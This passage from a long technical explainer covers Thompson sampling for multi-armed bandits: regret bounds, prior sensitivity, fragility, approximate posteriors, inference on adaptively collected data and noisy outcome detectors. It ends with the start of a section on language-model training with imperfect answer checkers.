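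With K separate arms and rewards between 0 and 1, Γ is at most K/2. For two arms with even starting odds, the entropy is 0.693, so the regret over 10,000 rounds is at most √(0.693 × 10,000), or 83. If the player starts out 90 per cent sure which arm is better, the entropy is 0.325 and the bound falls to 57. The earlier results assume a uniform prior, so they don't show how much good prior knowledge reduces regret.

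The bound for K separate arms can grow as √(K × T × ln K). *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* (Bubeck and Liu, 2013) removes the logarithm, proving that the expected regret is at most 14 × √(K × T) for any prior. It also cites a prior under which every policy loses at least √(K × T) / 20, so no bound that holds for every prior can grow more slowly. For two arms and 10,000 rounds, however, the new bound is 1,980, compared with 83 for the bound with the logarithm. The new bound is lower only when there are more than about 10^170 arms. *A Bit Better?* (2021) shows that the information-ratio method can also remove the logarithm if information is measured differently.

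### A good average or a guarantee for every problem

The bounds of Russo and Van Roy and the bound of 14 × √(K × T) apply to Bayesian regret, which is regret averaged over the prior. A policy can have low average regret and still do badly on an unlikely problem. If the average is at most 83, the regret under a hypothesis with a prior probability of 1 per cent could be as high as 8,300. The average is also meaningful only if the prior is right.

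The theorems of Agrawal and Goyal and of Kaufmann and colleagues have no such gap, since they hold for each set of success rates separately, but they cover only unrelated arms and a uniform prior. The information-ratio bound works for any prior and for arms related in complicated ways, where a guarantee for every problem is much harder to prove.

Prior knowledge can also change how the regret grows. The player in the example above knows the two success rates and only has to find out which arm has which. Bubeck and Liu proved that in this situation the regret of a version of Thompson sampling is at most Δ + 578/Δ, however many rounds there are. For a gap of 0.1 this bound is about 5,780, which is no help over 10,000 rounds because the player can lose at most 1,000, but the bound stays the same over 10 million rounds, when the player could lose a million.

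This does not contradict Lai and Robbins. Their argument depends on an imagined situation in which the best arm keeps its success rate but the other arm's rate is higher. A player who knows the two rates can rule this out. If the higher rate is 60 per cent, an arm that succeeds 60 per cent of the time must be the better one, so results from that arm are enough to identify it.

### Many related arms

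The standard model for related arms, such as the commuter's 184,756 routes, is the linear bandit. Each arm has d known numbers, called features, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. For the commuter, the features record which of the 220 stretches of road a route uses, and the weights are the average times on those stretches.

Russo and Van Roy proved that the information ratio is then at most d/2, whatever the number of arms. If the commuter also sees the time spent on each of the m stretches of the chosen route, and the delays are independent, the ratio is at most d/(2m²). If every route is equally likely to be the best at the start, the entropy is ln 184,756, or about 12.1. The table then shows how many mornings pass before the bound guarantees an average loss per trip below a tenth of the largest possible loss.

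| What one trip reveals | Limit on the information ratio | Mornings needed |
|---|---|---|
| The time for that route only, with no link to other routes | 92,378 | 112 million |
| The total time, which is a sum over 20 stretches | 110 | 133,000 |
| The time on each of the 20 stretches | 0.275 | 333 |

Learning is usually faster than these guarantees require, but they show how much the model of the road network helps. If every trip revealed the times of all the routes, the limit would be 1/2 regardless of the number of routes.

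The entropy becomes a problem when there are infinitely many arms, such as all the prices a shop could charge. Finding the exact best price takes an enormous amount of information. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) shows that approximate knowledge of the true rewards is enough for low regret, because similar arms have similar rewards.

These results are again averages over the prior. A guarantee for every problem is harder to obtain, because the error in the estimated weights may be concentrated in one direction. With 100 features, the estimate can be about ten standard deviations from the truth overall, but a draw from the posterior typically moves only about one standard deviation from the estimate in any single direction. If the whole error makes the best arm look bad, the draws will almost never make it look good.

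The usual remedy is to widen the posterior before drawing from it. *Variance-sensitive Thompson sampling for generalised linear bandits, revisited* (Perneczky, Abeille and Janz, 2026) multiplies the random part of each draw by four times the radius of a confidence region for the weights. After an initial phase, if that region contains the true weights, each draw has at least a 34 per cent chance of putting the best achievable reward at or above its true value. This steady chance of optimism plays the same role in the proof as the 24 per cent chance in the hospital example.

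Widening makes the player explore more than the data seem to justify. The regret bound then grows roughly as d^1.5 × √T, which is ten times d × √T when there are 100 features.

Whether the player needs the extra width depends on the problem. According to *Learning to Sparsify Stochastic Linear Bandits with Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret* (2026), earlier work showed that without enough widening, the regret can grow in proportion to T if the prior or the assumed noise is wrong. But Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke (2025), in *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)*, proved a bound of order d × √T × ln T with no widening, provided the set of actions is smoothly curved, like a ball. On such a set, a slightly different draw leads to a slightly different action, so the player keeps exploring in many directions. If the choice is among a short list of products, most draws lead to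 the same one, and the result does not apply.

Perneczky and colleagues extended this approach to generalised linear bandits, where the weighted sum passes through a curve, for instance to turn it into a click probability between 0 and 1. The main part of their bound shrinks with the variance of the reward at the best arm. If the best advertisement gets clicks from 1 per cent of visitors, the square root of the variance is about a fifth of what it would be at 50 per cent. They report that two earlier proofs of such a result, from 2022 and 2024, contain errors. Their own proof needs a warm-up phase in which the player deliberately tries the actions with the most uncertain rewards. It is still unknown whether a policy that updates its estimates with little computation after each round can work without a warm-up phase.

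Thompson sampling can also search for the highest point of an unknown curve by modelling the curve with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Takeno and Iwazaki (2026), in *On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization*, proved that for common classes of smooth functions the regret grows as √T, up to powers of ln T, with high probability. Earlier bounds grew faster for the rougher functions. They also showed that the method's reliability is limited, because in an example with two arms the regret is at least half the number of rounds with a probability that shrinks only as a power of T. The power in their proof is 17, so such runs are extremely rare.

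### A prior on the best arm only

A full prior can be awkward to specify and compute with. Suppose a doctor is choosing among nine doses and knows only that the benefit rises with the dose up to the best one and then falls. Standard Thompson sampling needs a probability distribution over all sets of nine average benefits with this shape, and it must draw from that distribution in every round.

Wang (2026), in *MINTS*, proposes a "minimalist" version of Thompson sampling that needs a prior only on which arm is best. For each arm, the player

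1. considers all the sets of averages that the known constraints allow and under which that arm is the best,
2. finds the one that makes the observed results most likely, and
3. multiplies this highest likelihood by the prior probability that the arm is best.

The player scales the results so that they add up to 1 and draws an arm with these probabilities. Statisticians call the quantity in step 2 a profile likelihood.

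Suppose six of ten patients on treatment A and one of two on treatment B have recovered, as in the trial above, and each treatment has a prior probability of one half of being the best. The doctor models the outcomes as normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. If A is the best, the closest-fitting averages are the observed rates, 0.6 and 0.5. If B is the best, its average can't be below A's, so the closest fit sets both to 7/12. The results are 0.97 times as likely under the second pair of averages as under the first, so MINTS chooses B with probability 49 per cent.

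Standard Thompson sampling chooses B 38 per cent of the time. With a hundred times as many patients and the same recovery rates, MINTS chooses B 3.4 per cent of the time and standard Thompson sampling 0.5 per cent. MINTS explores more here because it judges each treatment by its most favourable case rather than by all the possible cases together.

The extra exploration doesn't affect the long-run rate. For separate arms with finite-variance rewards and a single best arm, Wang proved that the regret in each individual run, divided by ln T, converges with probability 1 to the sum of 2/Δₐ over the worse arms. This sum is the Lai–Robbins limit for normally distributed rewards with variance 1, but the result holds even if the rewards aren't normally distributed. For rewards without extreme outliers, Wang also proved that the expected regret after any number of rounds is at most a constant times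 √(K × T × ln K), plus a small term for trying each arm once.

Knowing the shape of the dose curve reduces the regret further. When the average benefit rises to a peak and then falls, only the doses next to the best one contribute to the long-run regret. A dose further from the peak can't be the best unless the one next to the peak is also better than the doctor thinks, so checking the neighbours is enough. Suppose the fifth of the nine doses is the best and the average benefit falls by 0.1 with each step away from it. The regret then grows as 40 × ln T, instead of 83 × ln T for nine unrelated doses.

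MINTS has to solve one optimisation problem for every arm, though the doctor can save time by updating the probabilities only occasionally. It therefore suits problems with few options and complicated constraints on their averages. Wang notes that it has no advantage when the complexity is in the options themselves, as with the commuter's 184,756 routes.

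## How well does it work in practice, and when does it go wrong?

In Chapelle and Li's 2011 tests, Thompson sampling did better than the standard alternatives on simulated arms and advertisements, and it handled slow feedback on news articles best. Researchers have since identified cases where it does badly even though the player sees the true result of every choice. In most of these cases, the best arm gives poor results early on, and the player then tries it too rarely.

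### Simulated arms, advertisements and news

Chapelle and Li simulated problems with 10 or 100 arms, where the best arm succeeded half the time and the others all succeeded 48 per cent of the time or all 40 per cent. Thompson sampling with uniform priors had lower regret than a UCB rule with a tight confidence bound, and its regret grew at close to the Lai–Robbins rate. It also did better than UCB when the best of ten arms succeeded 10 per cent of the time and the others 8 per cent.

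Websites usually process clicks in batches, so Chapelle and Li also simulated delays. The player chose among ten items for a million rounds, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each round that a new item would replace one of them.

| Rounds between updates | Regret of UCB | Regret of Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,145 | 9,105 |
| 32 | 28,148 | 9,451 |
| 100 | 37,141 | 11,550 |
| 1,000 | 226,220 | 59,256 |

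UCB keeps choosing the same arm until new results arrive, so one bad choice can waste a whole batch. Thompson sampling makes a new draw every round, which spreads the batch over all the plausible arms.

The advertising test used real page visits and advertisements, but Chapelle and Li simulated the clicks, since nobody knows whether a visitor would have clicked on an advertisement that the site didn't show. For four days, each rule handled about 13,000 visits an hour, choosing from an average of 1,364 advertisements each time. A statistical model predicted the chance of a click from features of the user, the page and the advertisement, and Chapelle and Li updated it every hour.

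| Rule | Regret in click rate (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 3.81 |
| Thompson sampling, draws half as spread out | 3.72 |
| Confidence bound, best of three settings | 4.14 |
| Random choice 1 per cent of the time, otherwise greedy | 4.98 |
| Greedy | 5.00 |
| Random | 31.95 |

Thompson sampling had about a quarter less regret than the greedy rule. The greedy rule did fairly well, perhaps because differences among visitors and pages led it to try many advertisements even without deliberate exploration. Adding random choices hardly helped, because a random advertisement was usually a bad one. The simulated clicks came from the same type of model that the rules used for their predictions, so the test didn't measure how well the rules work when the model is wrong.

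The news test used real clicks. During a week in June 2009, Yahoo showed randomly chosen articles to some visitors to its front page, which produced more than 34 million records. To test a rule, Chapelle and Li replayed these visits and counted only those in which the rule chose the article the visitor had seen. About 20 articles were available at a time, so this kept roughly one visit in twenty, but the comparison was fair because the original choices were random. UCB did well with updates every ten minutes, but with hourly updates Thompson sampling got significantly more clicks than the other rules.

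### Low average regret, rare heavy losses

Halving the spread of the draws helped slightly in the advertising test. In Chapelle and Li's simulation with ten arms, narrower posteriors also often lowered the average regret, but the regret was then very large in some of the 1,000 runs.

*The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) proves that any rule that reaches the Lai–Robbins limit, including standard Thompson sampling, must sometimes lose heavily. The cause is nearly always an unlucky start with the best arm. The player then underrates that arm and rarely plays it, so few new results come in to correct the mistake. Overrating a worse arm corrects itself, because the player keeps playing it and sees more results.

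In the hospital example, early failures on treatment A delay its next trial. About 6.5 more early failures make the wait ten times as long, and a start that bad is about 1/47 as likely. Fan and Glynn's formula gives the same rate, since it implies that the chance of losing more than x falls no faster than about 1/x^1.68.

Normally distributed rewards are riskier, because there is no limit to how bad an early result can be. The chance that regret exceeds x falls only as about 1/x, so regret ten times as large is still about a tenth as likely. Average regret still grows logarithmically with the number of rounds T, but the average of its square grows roughly in proportion to T.

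If rewards vary more than the player assumes, even the average regret grows faster. For normal rewards whose true standard deviation is twice the assumed one, it grows roughly as T^0.75, where T is the number of rounds. Going from 1,000 rounds to a million then multiplies the regret by about 180, compared with about 2 when the assumed standard deviation is correct.

A typical run can look much better than the average, because rare but very bad runs can dominate the average. Han (2026), in *Thompson Sampling: Precise Arm-Pull Dynamics and Adaptive Inference*, proved that with a suitable distribution for the random draws, the number of plays of the worse arms in typical runs can grow as slowly as one likes. This doesn't contradict Lai and Robbins, whose limit applies to the average.

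The remedy is to explore more than is needed for the lowest average regret. Fan and Glynn showed that if a UCB player doubles the amount of exploration, a loss ten times as large is at least about a hundred times as rare, but the player plays the worse arms about twice as often. Their proof covers only UCB rules. The equivalent for Thompson sampling is to widen the posterior before drawing from it. According to *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (Yan and Zhong, 2026), Zhu and Simchi-Levi analysed the safety and robustness of such a rule in 2026.

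### Confident priors and wrong models

A bad prior can have the same effect as an unlucky start. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) studies a player who knows that one arm succeeds half the time and has two hypotheses about the other. For example, the other arm might succeed 60 per cent of the time, while the player gives that a 1 per cent chance and gives a 40 per cent success rate a 99 per cent chance.

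The player tries the better arm about once in 100 rounds and learns nothing between those trials. A success shortens the average wait for the next trial to 67 rounds, and a failure lengthens it to about 150. Since 60 per cent of trials succeed, the expected wait stays at exactly 100. Liu and Li proved the general result that the expected value of 1/p never changes, where p is the probability the player assigns to the true hypothesis.

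In a typical run p rises, and the rare runs in which it falls keep the average of 1/p constant. But even if successes arrive at a steady 60 per cent rate, the player spends about 1,270 rounds on the known arm and loses about 127 successes. With even starting odds, the loss would be about 1.3 successes.

Liu and Li found that worst-case regret over T rounds grows as √(T/p) when p, the prior probability of the true model, is small, and as √((1 − p) × T) when p is close to 1. Ignoring constants, worst-case regret is ten times √T if p is 1 per cent and a tenth of √T if p is 99 per cent.

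In a drug-dosing experiment in *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (2026), Thompson sampling with a prior based on a model of how the drug works cut regret by a factor of 1.8, compared with both an uninformed prior and the usual practice of dosing by body surface area. But some patients lack DPD, an enzyme that breaks down the chemotherapy drug fluorouracil, and a model that ignores this will be wrong for them. If the prior puts 80 per cent probability on the wrong one of eight doses and splits the rest evenly, the evidence has to overcome odds of 28 to 1 in favour of the wrong dose over the right one. The paper includes a formula for the minimum exploration this requires, which a clinic could use to estimate that amount before the first dose.

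A vague prior is the obvious precaution. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (Zhu, 2026) proves a regret bound for linear problems in which a wider prior adds only a "burn-in" term that doesn't grow with the number of rounds. The bound assumes that the true weights come from that prior.

Some priors that look vague are still too confident. Honda and Takemura (2013), in *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors*, studied normal rewards when the player knows neither the average nor the variance of each arm. Thompson sampling reaches the Lai–Robbins limit with a uniform prior on the variance, but not with the Jeffreys prior or the reference prior, two standard ways to express ignorance. With the Jeffreys prior, the regret grows as a power of T.

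Thompson sampling can go wrong when the best arm's first few results happen to be low and almost identical. The player concludes that the arm is reliably poor, and the draws for it stay close to its low average. A uniform prior gives more weight to large variances, so the player tries the arm again sooner. With the other two priors, such starts are rare, but the player then waits so long to retry the arm that the average wait is infinite. Honda and Takemura note that these priors still work well in most runs.

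More data may not help Thompson sampling if the truth is not among the hypotheses it considers. Suppose a doctor using it is sure that one of two treatments cures 70 per cent of patients and the other 30 per cent, but doesn't know which is which. In fact, A cures 60 per cent and B cures 80 per cent. Results from A suggest that A is the better treatment, and results from B suggest that B is. If the doctor starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely, the doctor settles on A about 18 per cent of the time and from then on cures 20 fewer patients per hundred, on average, than with B.

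*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026), which classifies how two-arm problems behave under a wrong model, calls this pattern self-confirming. In the opposite pattern, called self-defeating, playing either arm provides evidence for the other, so the player keeps switching. In the doctor's case, a prior that covers every pair of cure rates solves the problem.

### Approximate posteriors

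For models with many unknowns, the player usually has to approximate the posterior. Chapelle and Li did this for their click model by treating its weights as independent and normally distributed. The approximation worked well, with their 95 per cent intervals for click rates containing the true rate 95.1 per cent of the time.

Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) proved in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* that even a small error in approximating the posterior can make regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds if the error persists. Suppose an approximation gives the worse arm a 1 per cent chance of being chosen in every round, however strong the evidence against it. If the arms succeed 60 and 50 per cent of the time, this loses about 1,000 successes in a million rounds, whereas the Lai–Robbins formula gives a regret of about 68.

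An approximate posterior can also be too narrow. If the exact posterior gives the better of two arms a 1 per cent chance of being best and the approximation rounds this down to zero, the player never tries that arm. If results from the other arm give no information about which is better, the exact probability stays at 1 per cent and the player keeps choosing the worse arm.

Phan and colleagues simulated both errors with two arms whose average rewards were 0.6 and 0.5. The prior favoured the worse arm, giving it a mean of 0.9 and the better arm a mean of 0.1. Over 100 rounds, both errors led to more regret than exact Thompson sampling. Draws with 4.5 times the correct spread made the player keep trying the worse arm, and draws with 0.3 times the correct spread made the player mostly stay with it.

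One repair is to choose an arm at random occasionally, for example with probability 1/t in round t. This adds only about ten random choices in 10,000 rounds, but it ensures that the exact posterior eventually settles on the best arm. The repair works if the approximation has to give little probability to possibilities the exact posterior has nearly ruled out. Variational inference, a common method that fits a simple distribution to the posterior, is designed to limit how much probability such possibilities receive. Random choices don't help if the approximation keeps giving the worse arm a 1 per cent chance even after the exact posterior has settled.

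### Too many arms and too little time

The opposite problem, too much exploration, appears when there are more arms than the player could ever try. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) gives an example in which each arm pays a fixed amount. Every amount between 0 and 1 is equally likely until the player tries the arm and learns what it pays.

Suppose there are 100,000 arms and 1,000 rounds, and the player has already found an arm that gives a reward of 0.95. The player makes a draw for every untried arm, and at least one of these draws is practically certain to be above 0.95. The player therefore tries a new arm in almost every round and gets about 0.5 each time, for a total regret of about 500.

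Russo and Van Roy's fix is to look for an arm that is good enough. A player who keeps the first arm with a reward of at least 0.97 needs about 33 tries to find one. The search adds about 17 to the player's regret, and settling for slightly less than the best arm adds about 15 over the remaining rounds, for a total of about 31.

When rewards are noisy, the player draws an average reward for each arm, as before, and plays the first arm whose draw is above the threshold. Russo and Van Roy call this satisficing Thompson sampling. It needs much less information than a search for the best arm. With 100,000 equally promising arms, the entropy of the best arm is 11.5. The entropy of the first arm with an average reward of at least 0.9 is about 3.3, however many arms there are. But the player has to choose the threshold, which requires some idea of how good the best arms are and how much time is left.

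### Averages and confidence intervals

After a trial, the doctor usually wants to know how well each treatment works, as well as which one to use. Data from Thompson sampling can give misleading estimates of this, because earlier results affect how much data the doctor collects on each treatment.

Suppose a treatment cures half of all patients, and a doctor tries it on a second patient only if the first recovers. The observed cure rate is 0 half the time, 50 per cent a quarter of the time and 100 per cent a quarter of the time, so it averages 37.5 per cent, below the true 50 per cent. Thompson sampling has a milder version of this bias. A treatment that does badly at first gets fewer patients, so its low average tends to persist, while a treatment that does well gets more patients, whose results correct for a lucky start.

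Confidence intervals have a related problem. The usual 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of patients. The 1.96 multiplier is correct if the number of patients doesn't depend on the results. It is also correct for large trials if the number of patients would be nearly the same each time the trial was repeated, which statisticians call stability.

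Han worked out when Thompson sampling has this property, for a version with normally distributed draws. In long trials, the number of times each worse arm is played becomes predictable. If there is only one best arm, its number of plays also becomes predictable, and the usual intervals are then valid for all the arms. If two or more arms are tied for best, the share of rounds each one gets remains random, however long the trial lasts. The early results affect the shares, and the shares affect how quickly later results correct the early ones.

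For tied arms, the error of the average follows a skewed distribution that depends only on the number of tied arms. Han simulated it and found these values, in standard errors:

| Number of best arms | 2.5 per cent of errors are below | Half are below | 97.5 per cent are below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.96 | 0 | 1.96 |
| 2 | −2.57 | −0.22 | 1.90 |
| 3 | −2.52 | −0.30 | 1.84 |
| 4 | −2.52 | −0.34 | 1.82 |

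Averages for tied arms therefore tend to be too low. With two tied arms, a correct 95 per cent interval has to extend 2.57 standard errors above the average but only 1.90 below it. The usual interval misses the true value about one time in ten, instead of one in twenty. Han also simulated trials of 20,000 rounds with two or three tied arms. Intervals based on the corrected values contained the true averages about as often as they should, while the usual intervals contained them too rarely.

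To use the correction, the doctor has to know how many treatments are tied for best, which is often what the trial is meant to find out. Han's proof also doesn't cover the version with Beta distributions. Earlier work found the same instability in that version when two treatments are equally good, but there is still no general theory.

The alternative is to change the rule so that the usual intervals become valid. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025) proposed multiplying the variance of the draws by a factor that stays constant within each trial, and proved that this makes the intervals valid for two arms. Yan and Zhong extended the proof to any number of arms and any number of ties. With wider draws, tied arms end up with nearly equal shares, so the doctor doesn't need to know how many there are. Adding a bonus to each arm's average, as in UCB, has the same effect.

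The drawback of widening the draws is more exploration. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and a worse arm trails the best by 0.5, the long-run formulas give about 74 plays of that arm in 10,000 rounds of the standard version, and about 136 if the variance of the draws is doubled. The proof requires the widening factor to grow without limit as trials get longer, but it can grow extremely slowly. One factor that Yan and Zhong's theorem allows, log log log T, is only about 1 after a million rounds. The theorem therefore doesn't determine how much widening a trial of ordinary size needs.

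## What happens if a noisy detector's reports are taken as the truth?

If the same detector reads the results of every arm and its discrimination J is above zero, Thompson sampling still finds the best arm, but more slowly. If J is negative, Thompson sampling settles on the worst arm. If the detector is more reliable on some arms than on others, Thompson sampling can settle permanently on the wrong arm, even when the reports on every arm are fairly reliable.

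### The average of the reports

Suppose two treatments for an infection cure 60 and 50 per cent of patients. The doctor relies on a quick test to tell who has recovered. The test reports a recovery for 90 per cent of patients who have recovered (its detection probability) and for 20 per cent of those who haven't (its false-alarm probability). The doctor uses Thompson sampling with uniform priors and counts every reported recovery as a real one.

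If a treatment cures a share μ of its patients, correct reports of recovery come from that share and false alarms from the remaining 1 − μ. With detection probability d and false-alarm probability f, the average of the reports is

observed mean = d × μ + f × (1 − μ) = f + J × μ,

because J = d − f. The reports on the better treatment average 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.62, and those on the other average 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.55. False alarms raise both figures, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.10 to 0.07.

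Epidemiologists use the same formula in reverse, subtracting f from the observed mean and dividing by J to get the true mean. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 225 pregnant people in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test. Twelve of them, or 5.3 per cent, tested positive. The test detects about 94 per cent of infections and gives a false positive for about 3 per cent of uninfected people, so the corrected figure is 2.4 per cent.

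### One detector for every arm

A doctor who trusts the test faces an ordinary two-armed problem with success rates of 62 and 55 per cent. Because J is positive, the treatment with the higher cure rate also has the higher observed mean, so Thompson sampling gradually settles on it.

The Lai–Robbins formula, with the observed means in place of the true ones, gives the number of patients who receive the worse treatment. The divergence D(0.55, 0.62) is 0.0102, so in 10,000 rounds the doctor uses the worse treatment about 904 times. Each use loses 0.1 real recoveries on average, so the regret is about 90, compared with 45 if the doctor sees the true results.

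The detector shrinks the gap between the arms by a factor of J, and the number of plays needed to detect a gap grows as one over its square. Learning therefore slows by a factor of roughly 1/J²:

| Detection probability | False-alarm probability | J | 1/J² | Plays of the worse arm in 10,000 rounds | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 451 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 904 | 90 |
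| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 6.3 | 2,869 | 287 |

The 1/J² rule is less accurate when successes are rare, because false alarms then make up most of the reported successes. If the two treatments cured 5 and 4 per cent of patients, the test with J = 0.7 would slow learning by a factor of about eight instead of two.

Some detectors are designed to make errors. *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy* (Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann, 2017) considers a website that recommends items to users who want to keep their tastes private. A random step sometimes reverses a user's response before it reaches the website. No report may be more than e^ε times as likely under one true response as under the other, so a smaller ε means stricter privacy. With ε = 1, the most informative scheme passes on the true response 73 per cent of the time, so J is 0.46 and learning takes nearly five times as long as it would with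 unaltered responses.

For small ε, J is about ε/2, so the 1/J² rule predicts that regret grows as 1/ε². *Multi-Armed Bandits with Local Differential Privacy* (2020) proves that no algorithm can avoid this growth.

Knowing the error rates wouldn't change which treatment the doctor chooses, because correcting both draws with the same formula, (draw − 0.2)/0.7, leaves the higher draw higher. The correction matters only if the doctor also wants to know the actual cure rates.

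### A detector that misleads

Now suppose that the test reports a recovery for 20 per cent of patients who have recovered and 90 per cent of those who haven't, perhaps because the laboratory has mixed up the labels. J is −0.7, and the observed means are 0.48 for the better treatment and 0.55 for the worse one. The doctor uses the better treatment about 940 times in 10,000 rounds and loses about 906 recoveries. More reports make the doctor more confident in the wrong choice. With ten treatments, the doctor would settle on the worst one.

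At J = 0, the reports on both treatments have the same average, so the doctor does no better on average than with an even split.

A doctor who knows that J is negative can choose the treatment with the lower draw, which works about as well as a detector with J = 0.7. Rogan and Gladen argued that a procedure counts as a "test" only if it does better than chance, but Edwards and colleagues point out that their correction also works for one that does worse. As long as the same detector reads every arm, the doctor needs to know only the sign of J.

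### Reliability that differs between arms

The second treatment might relieve the symptom that the test measures, even in patients it doesn't cure. Suppose that the detection and false-alarm probabilities are 0.7 and 0.1 for patients on the better treatment, and 0.9 and 0.2 for patients on the other. The observed means are then

- 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.46 for the treatment that cures 60 per cent, and
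- 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.55 for the treatment that cures 50 per cent.

The test is fairly good for both groups, with J at 0.6 and 0.7, but the doctor settles on the wrong treatment. The doctor loses about 943 recoveries over 10,000 rounds and about 9,930 over 100,000 rounds. This regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, as it would if the doctor had never tried the better treatment.

A small difference in reliability can make Thompson sampling favor the wrong treatment. If J is 0.7 for both treatments, the observed gap is 0.07, so this happens when the wrong treatment's false-alarm probability is more than 0.07 higher than the other's.

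Medical researchers call errors non-differential if they are equally common in the groups being compared, and differential if they are not. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, non-differential errors about who was exposed to a substance usually make its effect look smaller.

*Reporting practices and impact of withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment on outcomes* describes simulations of trials for acute brain injury in which some patients' outcomes are recorded wrongly. In blinded trials, these errors made both benefits and harms look smaller. Typically, they caused a treatment that helped or harmed patients to appear neutral in 23.5 per cent of trials. In unblinded trials, the direction of the bias varied, and modestly effective treatments tended to look better as the errors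 became more common.

Other standard rules fail in the same way. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (2025) studies feedback whose bias changes over time. A worse arm can look best early on, so a UCB rule that ignores the bias keeps choosing it, and its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the doctor knows the error rates for each treatment, a small change to Thompson sampling solves the problem. Gajane and colleagues call this setting a corrupt bandit. In their version, the doctor keeps the usual Beta distribution for each treatment's observed mean. Before comparing the draws, the doctor converts each one into a true mean by subtracting that treatment's false-alarm probability and dividing by its J.

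In the doctor's case, draws near 0.46 for the better treatment become values near 0.6, and draws near 0.55 for the other become values near 0.5, so the better treatment ranks higher again. The method also works if J is negative for some arms, as long as it isn't zero for any.

Gajane and colleagues proved that in the long run no good policy can play a worse arm less often than ln T / D(λ, λ′), and that their version of Thompson sampling reaches this limit. Here λ is the worse arm's observed mean, and λ′ is the observed mean it would have if it were as good as the best arm. For the doctor, λ is 0.55 and λ′ is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.62. These are the same numbers as with a shared detector, so the doctor again uses the worse treatment about 904 times and loses about 90 recoveries. The formula does not include the test's reliability on the better treatment, because the doctor uses that treatment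 almost all the time and collects plenty of reports on it.

One experiment tested the method on ten arms over 100,000 rounds. The best arm succeeded 90 per cent of the time and the others 80 per cent, but reports on the best arm were only 60 per cent accurate, compared with 90 per cent for the others, so the reports averaged 0.58 for the best arm and 0.74 for the rest. By these figures, a player who takes the reports as the truth loses almost 10,000 successes, while the long-run lower limit on losses for a player who corrects them is about 530. In the experiment, the corrected rules' advantage over the ordinary ones grew with the number of rounds.

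Correcting each report before using it is less effective. With detection and false-alarm probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, a reported success would count as 1.14 and a reported failure as −0.29. These values have the right average but are more spread out than real results. Gajane and colleagues found that an ordinary bandit rule does worse with corrected values than their method, because the ordinary rule doesn't account for the extra spread.

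A correction can only be as accurate as the error rates it uses. In the HIV example, the corrected figure of 2.4 per cent has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false-alarm probability, which researchers had measured on only 32 people without HIV.

### When the error rates are unknown

Suppose the doctor doesn't know the error rates, which may differ between the treatments. After a very long trial, the reports average 0.46 for one treatment and 0.55 for the other. These averages fit the case above, in which the first treatment is better. They fit equally well with a perfect test and true cure rates of 46 and 55 per cent, which would make the second treatment better.

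No rule can avoid this problem, because both situations produce the same reports with the same probabilities. Any rule therefore gives the second treatment to the same share x of patients in both, on average. It loses 0.1 × x recoveries per patient in one situation and 0.09 × (1 − x) in the other. The best compromise is an x of about 0.47, which loses about 474 recoveries per 10,000 patients in either situation.

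Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would determine its value. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, explain why the true rate of disease isn't identifiable from a single imperfect test. There are three unknowns, the true rate and the test's two error rates, but the data provide only one number, the share of positive results.

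Knowing the error rates roughly may not be enough to identify the better treatment. Suppose the doctor knows that for both treatments the detection probability is between 0.7 and 0.9 and the false-alarm probability is between 0.1 and 0.2. The first treatment could then cure anywhere from 37 to 60 per cent of patients, and the second from 50 to 75 per cent. The ranges overlap, so the doctor still can't be sure which is better.

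The missing information has to come from another source. Lewis and Torgerson describe a design that uses two tests on two populations with different rates of disease, which gives six independent counts for estimating six unknowns. It works only if the tests make independent errors, and it can do very badly if the two populations have similar rates. Another option is to pay for better reports. *Beyond Static Bias* (2026) simulates a choice among several ways of prompting a language model. In the simulation, a cheap automated judge has a lasting bias that differs from prompt to prompt, and a more expensive verifier is also available.

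Agarwal and Manwani (2020), in *Learning Multiclass Classifier Under Noisy Bandit Feedback*, instead use known cases to estimate the error rates. Their program sorts images into categories and is told only whether each answer is right or wrong, and that feedback is sometimes false. They assume that every category has at least one "perfect example", an image whose category is certain, and they estimate the error rates from the feedback on those images. With handwritten digits and true error rates of 25 per cent in both directions, the estimates were 25 and 26 per cent. When both true rates were 40 per cent, the estimates were 40 and 51 per cent. Those estimates give a J of 0.09 instead of 0.2, so a correction based on them would make every difference between arms appear more than twice its true size.

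### Language models trained with a noisy checker

A recent result in AI research also depends on the sign of J, although it doesn't involve Thompson sampling. Developers often train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to each problem, the checker marks each one right or wrong, and training makes answers with above-average marks more likely. The checker is a detector, and it can be wrong, as when a set of tests passes faulty code.

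Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, treat each way of answering a problem as an arm. In the simplest version of their model, the share p of wrong answers changes at a rate proportional to

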